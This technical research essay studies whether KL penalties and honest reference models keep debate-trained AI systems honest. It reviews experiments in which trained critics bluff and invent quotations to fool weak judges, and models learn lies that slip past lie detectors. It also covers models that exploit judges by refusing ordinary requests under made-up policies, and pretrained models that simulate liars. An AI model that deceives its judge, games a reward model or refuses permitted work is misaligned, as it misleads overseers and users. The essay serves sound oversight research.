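The Google DeepMind experiment of August 2026 is the best evidence about what happens to an honest critic that cannot win by agreeing. A solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic commented on it, and a judge decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues did not assign anyone an answer, but when the solver received a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$, so the critic lost reward by helping the judge accept a correct solution.

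They trained one model to play both roles. It was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. Both players reasoned privately before writing the text the judge saw. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

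When the researchers rewarded the solver directly for correct answers, its accuracy peaked at 77.3%. With a weak model as the judge, adding a critic raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to 77.3%. The 77.3% figure comes from only one run, while the other two pool three runs without a critic and four with one.

The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It told the critic to explain the one error that changed the answer if the solution was wrong, and to say the solution was right if it was. This is the concession standard, and the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. A second version of the prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts,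 so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

This is unsurprising given the incentive. A critic that confirmed a correct solution could expect almost no reward, while an objection that changed one of the judge's eight votes earned 0.125. Rewards this small are enough to change a model's behavior if nothing counteracts them.

The critic was more dishonest when the judge was weaker. Against the standard judge, it mostly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, or quibbled over ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. It sometimes bluffed. In one debate, it claimed that a fully correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge,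 the critic relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy under the weakened judge almost to the level it had reached under the standard one. But the critic kept bluffing, and the solver responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Although the verdicts improved, the individual speeches did not, so a developer who wants to keep the model honest can't judge success by the verdicts alone.

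Apart from the invented quotations, it is hard to say whether the critic was contradicting its own beliefs. The researchers separately trained a critic on true labels to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. A model of this kind can therefore recognise many of the correct solutions that the competitive critic attacked, but this doesn't prove that the competitive critic believed they were correct at the time. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, so arguing effectively for the truth was apparently harder to learn than finding objections.

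Kenton and colleagues also tried prompting for dishonesty, telling the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one reply that included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about a fifth of training, the solver had learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as with normal prompts. The researchers think solving the problem properly was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

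The critic did not recover in the same way. Against the weakened judge, a critic prompted to mislead invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not correct this because the judge kept believing the critic. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a critic with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues call such prompts a relatively mild test, and they did not test models that had learned to be dishonest, leaving that for later work. Still, in both results, training moved the model toward whichever was the easier way to win, honesty or dishonesty.

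A KL penalty ought to help in this situation, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether it does. Kenton and colleagues describe their training algorithm only as proprietary, and do not report whether it included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Either the penalty was too weak to preserve the critic's concessions, or there was no penalty and nobody has yet tested whether anchoring would have preserved them. Reporting the penalty strength, and how often the critic confirmed correct solutions at each stage, would settle much of this.

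A penalty could also have done harm in the runs where the solver was prompted to mislead. The usual penalty gives the reference the same prompt as the trained model, so the reference would have given wrong answers too, and anchoring to it would have slowed the solver's return to correct ones.

### Whether playing a role changes what a model believes

A model that argues for falsehoods might come to believe them. If it did, its speeches for the false side would become sincere, and its honest answers to ordinary questions would become less accurate. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied a related case by having language models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five typical people of some era. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would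 have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They also wrote 120 false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected.

The researchers measured belief with probes and with behavioural tests. The probes used the model's internal activity to score each statement on a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. For the behavioural tests, the researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. Then they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

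Most of the comparison used Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting made it identify as the character every time, and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per character did so 98.4% of the time. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, rewards in-character answers over the model's usual ones and then fine-tunes the model on its own descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, the researchers included a model with *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice.

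| Intervention on Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false claims | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false claims from the other two, and its probe score covers only claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The contrast between the two kinds of character training is clearer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model usually withdrew the character's false beliefs under mild pressure, often while still speaking in character. It stood by true claims from the character's era 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to any challenge. After Open Character Training, it stood by the false claims much more often. The smaller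 Qwen 3 8B showed the same pattern, standing by 17.3% of false claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.6% after Open Character Training.

The probes are the weaker part of the evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Probe scores did predict behaviour on individual statements, but the correlation was only 0.21.

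The study included no debates, so applying its results to debaters takes some guesswork. A debater prompted to defend a side is most like a model prompted to play Darwin, and the results suggest that such a model still represents the facts much as before. If so, a model can serve as a reference on assigned sides without losing the beliefs that make its other answers honest, and developers can still learn those beliefs by asking it outside the debate. But a long training run that rewards a debater for defending falsehoods is more like Open Character Training, which also favours some answers over others and did change how the model reasoned. So developers should measure the trained model's beliefs again instead of assuming that they match the reference's.

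### Whether each role needs its own reference

Formally, each role already has its own reference, because the KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference model on the same prompt, and the prompt includes the role. One set of weights therefore gives different distributions of speeches for a solver, a critic and a debater on an assigned side. A second set is necessary only if one model cannot behave well in all of these roles. That could happen if demonstrations of forceful criticism made the model less candid in its own answers. Kenton and colleagues mention a related worry, that the two roles of their trained model may have interfered with each other because they shared weights. They note that separate models would have doubled the memory needed.

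Each role needs its own test. For a solver, the ordinary lie rate works. For a critic, testers should count how often it attacks solutions it believes are correct and how often it makes up supporting details. For a debater on an assigned side, it makes sense to exclude the assigned conclusion, provided the judge knows it was assigned, and to count every supporting claim. The lie rate is then the share of the speech's other factual claims that contradict the model's beliefs. Misleading truths need a separate count here too, since sincere advocacy allows them.

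The wording of the role prompt is part of the reference. Under the prompt that Carro and colleagues wrote, even a model that is very honest elsewhere would have to argue from premises it rejects, and anchoring to it would preserve exactly that. One way round this is to give the two models different instructions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c_{\text{win}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,c_{\text{honest}})\big)$$

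Here the trained model gets the prompt $c_{\text{win}}$, an instruction to win the debate, and the reference gets $c_{\text{honest}}$, an instruction to argue the side using only claims it believes. The penalty is then large for a false claim that the reference would almost never make under honest instructions, even if the competitive prompt encourages it. But the two models differ from the start of training, so the penalty also discourages harmless differences in style and emphasis, and perhaps some good arguments. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tried this.

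Where the game allows it, it is simpler to use a critic that may agree with the answer and is rewarded for being right about the solution. That reward requires an independent way to tell who was right, which is missing on the hardest questions. If the judge's verdict is the only reward available, someone usually has to oppose the answer. Developers can then ask, at most, that the reference model oppose it with claims the model believes, and that the judge know the model was told to oppose it.

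## How honest a reference has to be

Any reference model lies occasionally, and if the judge rewards its lies, training makes them more common. The reference's lies need to be rarer when lying gets more extra reward or the KL penalty is weaker.

### The odds of lying after training

The formula for the penalised optimum multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula by setting the slope of the objective to zero, which leads to a useful condition. At the optimum, the quantity

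$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

has the same value for every answer the reference might give. If one answer had a higher value than the rest, the model could do better by giving it more often. Training therefore makes a well-rewarded answer more common until the penalty on it cancels its extra reward.

Suppose that on some question every lie earns $D$ more reward than an honest answer. Let $p$ be the reference's lie rate on that question and $q$ the trained model's. Setting the quantity above equal for lies and honest answers, and rearranging, gives

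$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{D/\beta}.$$

Each fraction is the odds of lying, so a lie rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Training multiplies the reference's odds by $e^{D/\beta}$.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this exponential form with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which describes how particles spread over states of different energy. The penalty strength corresponds to temperature. When the penalty is weak, nearly all the probability falls on the answers with the highest reward.

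### How rare the reference's lies must be

The judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment gave rewards between 0 and 1. If a lie turns a certain loss into a certain win, $D$ is 1, and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1 makes $D/\beta$ equal to 10. A lie that wins only one extra vote out of eight gives the same ratio if $\beta$ is 0.0125.

At a ratio of 10, training multiplies the odds of lying by about 22,000. A reference that lies 1% of the time becomes a model that lies about 99.6% of the time, and one that lies once in a million answers becomes a model that lies about 2% of the time. To keep the trained model's lie rate under 1%, the reference must lie fewer than about 4.6 times in ten million answers. Measuring a rate that low would take millions of samples.

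| $D/\beta$ | Odds of lying multiplied by | Lie rate of 1% becomes | Lie rate of one in a million becomes | Reference lie rate that keeps the result under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million | 0.37% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 0.015% | 6.8 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 4.6 in ten million |
| 20 | 485 million | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 2.1 in 100 billion |

These numbers make more sense when the extra reward for lying is compared with the KL divergence that lying requires. If the reference lies with probability $p$, a model that always lies has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from it. That is 4.6 nats for a reference that lies 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats for one that lies once in a million answers. The extra reward, converted into nats, is $D/\beta$. If this is 10, it is well above the first divergence but below the second. Because the divergence grows logarithmically,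 making the reference lie a hundred times less often adds only 4.6 nats.

A stronger penalty would also hold back good answers, because the same multiplier applies to them. At a ratio of 10, a correct solution that the reference produces 1% of the time also rises to 99.6%, provided it earns the same extra reward over the alternatives. At a ratio of 1, it rises only to 2.7%, so the model barely learns. Anchoring works best when the reference produces good answers much more often than convincing lies, because a developer can then choose a penalty that makes good answers common while keeping lies rare. This is hardest on difficult questions, where the reference may hardly ever produce the right answer.

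### What the formula assumes

The formula holds the opponent and the judge fixed. In a real debate, the opponent may learn to expose a lie that used to work, which lowers $D$. The debater may also find a part of the subject where the judge is easier to fool, which raises $D$. The thresholds in the table are therefore only as accurate as the developer's guess at the largest $D$ that will occur during training.

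The formula also assumes that all lies earn the same reward, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Suppose the reference lies 1% of the time, and 99 in every 100 of its lies earn no more than an honest answer. The remaining one is very convincing, with $D/\beta$ equal to 10. The average $D/\beta$ across lies is then 0.1, for which the formula gives a lie rate of 1.1% after training. The true rate is 69%, nearly all of it the convincing lie, because training reinforces each lie according to its own reward. A developer therefore needs to know how often the reference tells its most convincing lies, which the overall lie rate may not show.

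Lies concentrated on a few questions do less harm than the same average lie rate spread evenly. If the reference always lies on one question in a thousand and never on the others, its average lie rate stays at 0.1% after training, because the model has no lies to amplify on the other 999. If the reference instead lied 0.1% of the time on every question, a ratio of 10 would raise the rate to 96%. For a given ratio, applying the formula to the average lie rate therefore gives the worst case.

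Finally, the formula describes a fully optimised model. In practice, training stops early, and a model cannot learn to repeat a lie that it never produces during training. A developer who samples 150,000 answers during training would probably never see a one-in-a-million lie. This gives some protection, but relying on it would be unwise. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference's, and that imperfect training stays close to this rate if the errors are small. "Success" here means earning the reward, so a lie that the judge accepts also counts.

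### Varying the penalty when lies pay

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is probably the closest experiment to the situation the formula describes. Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant about awkward information it has. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They call a reply deceptive only if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the model has the facts in its context when it lies.

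The researchers imagined a developer with many cheap labellers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it, and a few expensive ones, who prefer the truth. A lie detector trained on the model's internal activity selects the replies that go to the expensive labellers. In the experiment, fixed rewards replaced both groups: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a lie it caught. The researchers used these rewards to simulate choices between pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score highly on the reward model.

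With a detector that caught about 68% of lies and a KL penalty below 0.05, around 90% of the trained model's replies were lies that the detector missed. The share of deceptive replies fell towards zero as the penalty grew stronger. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the penalty, which many people see as a way to keep text fluent, helped keep the model honest.

The direction of this result agrees with the formula. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so $D/\beta$ is 20 at a penalty strength of 0.05 and 10 at the researchers' default of 0.1. Comparing the numbers as well requires the reference model's own lie rate, which is less clear from the experiment.

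Cundy and Gleave made the reference by fine-tuning Llama on the replies that their simulated labellers preferred. Those labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. At 68% detection, their figures imply that roughly 27% of the preferred replies were deceptive. Yet they report that the reference did not lie "at a substantial rate", though they give no number in the text. They suggest that one pass through such noisy data was too little for the model to learn the pattern. Before this fine-tuning, Llama lied 22% of the time. Some of its lies were trivial, and others came in conversations where the context said that outsiders had forced the assistant to lie.

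A lying rate of 1% could easily count as not substantial, but it is more than 20,000 times the threshold for a ratio of 10. If the reference lied that often, and its lies escaped the detector as often as those in the dataset, a fully optimised model would lie almost all the time at the default penalty. It would still lie about half the time at a penalty strength of 0.17, and getting the rate under 2% would require a strength of about 0.55. Cundy and Gleave's penalty might therefore have worked less well with longer training or a more accurate reward model.

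Other results in the paper support this explanation. The formula implies that raising the share of lies the detector catches from 68% to 91% should help only modestly, because the share that escapes falls by a factor of less than four. In the experiment, it helped so much that the penalty strength then made little difference. Cundy and Gleave think this was because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn which ones would be rewarded. When they trained a reward model on the true rewards instead, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, rather than about 60%, before the trained model became honest.

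They also trained models with direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of sampling new ones. These models lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, and the penalty strength made no significant difference. The two algorithms have much the same optimum, so they probably differed in how close they came to it. Much of the honesty in this experiment therefore came from incomplete optimisation, and better training could remove it.

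Cundy and Gleave worried that larger models would learn more efficiently and so sooner find lies that the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on models of up to 405 billion parameters and found the opposite on balance. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This is encouraging, though 14% is still a lot for a system people would rely on to be honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that anyone who reads a DolusChat conversation can spot the lie from its context, whereas developers want oversight games for questions where the judge cannot check the answer.

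### Penalties that did not stop exploitation

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) found no such benefit from the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, used those small judges to train other models, and checked the resulting models with the large judge. If a model's score from the small judge kept rising while its score from the large one fell, it was exploiting the small judge.

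Liu and colleagues found that every model they trained with small judges that gave a score without reasoning first ended up exploiting the judge. They then added a KL penalty, using the largest of these judges and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Runs at all five penalty strengths (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) ended in similar exploitation.

This result may be compatible with Cundy and Gleave's, although the two seem to conflict. Cundy and Gleave's penalty also failed at strengths below 0.05, and only the two highest strengths that Liu and colleagues tried reach the range where it began to help. Penalty strengths also mean different things in the two experiments, because Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each group of eight replies, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and applied the penalty separately. Suppose seven replies in a group get the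 same score and the eighth gets a higher one by exploiting the judge. After rescaling, the exploit is about three units ahead, whether its original lead was a tenth of a point or nine points. At the strongest penalty they tried, 0.1, that corresponds to a $D/\beta$ of about 30. This is only a rough estimate, because real groups contain other differences in score, which shrink the gap. But it suggests that a penalty of 0.1 was very weak in this setting, and that no ordinary reference could have been good enough.

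Liu and colleagues also measured exploitation of the judge rather than lying. A reply can win undeserved points through flattery or padding, and the starting model may already have done both fairly often. An honest reference would not prevent either, because neither requires a false statement.

Another of their experiments suggests that an exploit's rarity in the starting model can delay it without preventing it. When they trained models with small judges that reasoned before scoring, and no penalty, the models' scores from the large judge rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a made-up usage policy and praise its own refusal, and the large judge gave these replies high scores. The starting model presumably produced such replies very rarely, if at all, but by step 700 the model had sampled at least 700,000 replies.

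In ordinary practice, penalties are getting weaker. Liu and colleagues used none by default, because they found that a penalty did not improve performance. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalties they relied on would be practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $D/\beta$ grows without limit for any lie that increases reward, and so does the honesty required of the reference.

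### Whether a good game needs an honest anchor

When lies get less reward than honest answers, the reference hardly matters as long as the penalty is weak. Suppose a lie gets 0.5 less reward than an honest answer, and the reference lies 22% of the time, as the original Llama model did on DolusChat. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the trained model lies about 13 times in a million answers. With a strength of 0.5, it lies 9% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to a dishonest reference. A weak penalty or none is therefore better for anyone confident that the game rewards honesty.

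The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs defines honesty as giving correct answers, and it does not rely on a KL penalty or on the honesty of the starting model. They first argue that training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by playing differently. They then argue that debaters at such an equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising over time, and a few errors cannot do serious harm in the chosen setting.

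The second step amounts to a claim that $D$ is negative on nearly all questions. To support it, Buhl and colleagues propose a version of debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. They hope this will stop a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument.

The first step needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not missing out on much reward by avoiding certain strategies. A model might avoid a high-reward strategy, perhaps to keep training from reinforcing it. A dishonest model could then stay dishonest even though honesty would earn more reward. One suggestion is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward does not drop much, that is evidence that it was not avoiding much better strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody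 yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

In the third step, the system's answers and actions go through further debates while people are using it, and developers keep retraining it on the verdicts. This addresses a weakness of a fixed anchor, because a penalty applied only during training does nothing about new kinds of question that come up later. Each finished research paper also gets a stricter check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

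If it works, all of this seems preferable to relying on a reference, because a reference could lie only a few times in ten million answers, while a good game could start from an ordinary model. Some evidence also suggests that training can overcome a dishonest start. Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to ignore an instruction to mislead, though their critic did not.

The argument depends on the judge being right where it matters, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but $D$ stays positive for any falsehood that reliably persuades the judge, and continued training does not fix that. Repeating the final check doesn't help much either, because every debate about the paper goes to a judge with the same blind spot. The safety case allows for some such errors by assuming each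 is as harmful as possible and requiring a setting in which serious harm would take many of them.

The UK AISI alignment team, to which the safety case belongs, writes in its research agenda that it does not expect debate to converge to approximate honesty until somebody solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. The agenda proposes testing KL-penalised training, but only as a way to make a model choose unpredictably among acceptable solutions, so that it cannot pick the one that serves a hidden aim. Buhl and colleagues do not think their safety case sketch could support a strong argument with current techniques.

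Exploration guarantees also conflict with anchoring. An exploration guarantee shows that the model has found nearly all the available reward, including any it could get by lying. Anchoring limits how far the model goes in search of reward, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, less exploration went with more honesty. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration will not necessarily help if the reward is bad. Developers should therefore explore thoroughly when they trust the judge and anchor strongly when they do not, but on hard questions they may not know whether to trust it.

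The two approaches can still support each other, because a better game lowers $D$ even if it doesn't make $D$ negative. Halving the advantage of lying, so that $D/\beta$ falls from 10 to 5, raises the reference lie rate that a developer can accept from 0.46 per million to 68 per million. That is a factor of 148, so it helps more than making the reference a hundred times more honest. Lowering $D/\beta$ to 1 raises the acceptable rate to 0.37%, which a developer could check with a few thousand well-chosen questions.

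## Pretrained models: human falsehoods and simulated liars

A pretrained model is an obvious candidate for an honest reference because it hasn't been rewarded for winning arguments or pleasing a judge. But it predicts what people write, which includes many falsehoods. It also imitates whatever speaker the context suggests, and that speaker may be a liar. Imitating liars is probably the worse problem for anchoring, because it can produce false answers to any question, whereas popular falsehoods affect only particular questions.

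### Falsehoods that people repeat

The argument from imitation has four steps:

1. Pretraining brings the model's probabilities closer to how often each continuation follows in the training text.
2. After some questions, people write a particular falsehood more often than the truth.
3. A good predictor will therefore give that falsehood, and a better predictor will give it more often.
4. The model has the information to know better, so the falsehood is a lie and not a sincere mistake.

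Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested the first three steps, mainly on GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI. They call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely in the model's training text. GPT-3 answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, which is off by a factor of ten, because it had not learned to multiply. It also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which is an imitative falsehood because people do write this. A model that predicts text better should get the multiplication right but repeat the claim about coughing more often.

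The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as true if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is true. The researchers rated separately whether each answer was informative.

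| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| The same, with a "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

Larger models did worse, both in GPT-3 and in the other families tested. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

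The table suggests a milder reading of this result. True but uninformative answers fell from about 23% of the smallest model's output to 2% of the largest's, while the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall with size. The larger models gave definite answers more often, and on these questions those answers were usually false.

Dropping the questions that the largest model got right also lowered its score. But on the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so the form of the questions did not cause the decline. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference. The evidence that the models were imitating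 human falsehoods is therefore fairly good, at least for models of that time.

It is harder to establish whether GPT-3 had correct answers that it failed to give. The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but mostly by making the model noncommittal. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points. If the model had been withholding many correct answers, asking for the truth should have brought out more of them. Some of its imitative falsehoods may have been sincere, in the sense that it had no better answer to give.

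### How newer pretrained models do

The downward trend with size reversed in larger models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on TruthfulQA with scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, across 63 pretrained models from 16 families. Within the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, truthfulness fell almost exactly in step with improvements in reasoning. Among larger models, the two rose together. The trend reversed at sizes from about 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. Phi and Qwen3, which relied on more carefully selected training data, showed no fall at any size tested.

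The general pattern is plausible, but the details are less certain. For Pythia, Amin estimates that the reversal occurs at 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model. A rising trend also doesn't mean a high score. From the 1-billion to the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%. The TruthfulQA questions and answers have been public since 2021, so the training data of later models may include them.

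More pretraining does not steadily help either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo3, a newer model in the same line. In one test, the prompt labels several obvious claims as true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then has to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and common misconceptions. To pass, it must infer from the examples that the labels depend on whether a claim is true, rather than whether it sounds true. OLMo3 switched back and forth between these two interpretations throughout pretraining.

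The switches can be sudden. In a related test, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3, and the model must calculate the next answer instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses.

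A developer choosing a reference may therefore learn little about one checkpoint by testing its neighbour. The last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best, either. Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning, including some safety examples, to checkpoints taken after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. They then tried to trick each model by writing the beginning of a harmful answer for it. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%.

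### The speaker behind the text

Even a model that encoded every fact in TruthfulQA might output falsehoods, because its predictions depend on who seems to be speaking. In 2022, the writer known as janus described language models as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues argued that a conversational system is best understood as playing a role, and Hubinger and colleagues examined how to get useful work from a predictive model by *conditioning* it, which means choosing a context that makes useful text the most likely continuation.

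Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, bring these ideas together. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many speakers, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The argument against a pretrained reference runs as follows:

1. Speakers differ in what they believe and in how honestly they report it, so working out who is speaking helps to predict what comes next.
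2. A good predictor therefore infers a speaker from the context and continues as that speaker would.
3. Some speakers lie, and a debate that someone badly wants to win is the kind of setting in which people do.
4. So a pretrained model will sometimes debate as a liar, even about facts it could state correctly.

There is good evidence that models infer who is speaking, often from very slight clues. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 between 90 and 102 unremarkable facts about a historical figure's life, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the larger OLMo3 model identified Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time. It was less reliable at using the identification to answer questions about related facts, such as the name of his doctor, and its accuracy on these swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

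Simulating a liar also requires some grasp of the truth. Marks and colleagues quote a story that a pretrained version of Anthropic's model Claude helped to write. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the model must track both what David wants and what he lets Linda see.

The third step is the least certain, because it depends on how much probability a particular debate prompt gives to liars. Telling the model that it is an AI may not help. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of AI villains. Claude Opus 4 is a fine-tuned assistant, but Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that fine-tuning taught it this goal, and suggest it came from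 stories about AI in the pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* discusses which speakers that data should contain.

Marks and colleagues expect that training a model on an answer makes it more like the kind of character who would give that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, because a person who would deliberately write such code is more likely to behave badly in other ways. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also supports this persona account, finding that an assistant fine-tuned on stories about human characters can take on those characters' traits. If rewards work the same way, rewarding one convincing lie in an oversight game could make the model more likely to lie on other questions too.

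Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and only runs the characters. At the other, something with its own aims is playing the assistant and could stop. The first view is the usual one for a model that has only been pretrained, and it is enough to support the objection, because a simulated liar can still mislead a judge.

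### What it costs to become the liar

A KL penalty is supposed to make lying expensive, but simulated speakers make it cheap. Suppose that on some prompt, 5% of the reference's probability belongs to a fluent liar and the rest to an honest speaker. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe pretrained models as mixtures of this kind, with a great many speakers in place of two. If $L$ is the liar's distribution over whole answers and $H$ the honest speaker's, then

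$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=0.05\,L(y\mid x)+0.95\,H(y\mid x).$$

The reference gives every answer at least 5% of the probability that the liar gives it, so the ratio $L/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is never more than 20. A trained model that becomes the liar entirely therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of

$$\mathrm{KL}(L\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y L(y\mid x)\ln\frac{L(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\ln 20\approx 3.0\text{ nats}.$$

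This limit applies to the whole answer, however long it is. The reason is that the reference also infers who is speaking. Once it has seen a few sentences in the liar's voice, it expects more of the same, and continuing to lie is no longer a departure from it. Suppose each sentence the liar writes is ten times as likely to come from the liar as from the honest speaker:

| Sentence | Reference's probability, beforehand, that the speaker is the liar | Cost of the sentence | Total so far |
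|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.93 nats | 1.93 nats |
| 2 | 34% | 0.89 nats | 2.82 nats |
| 3 | 84% | 0.16 nats | 2.98 nats |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 nats | 2.99 nats |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.002 nats | 3.00 nats |

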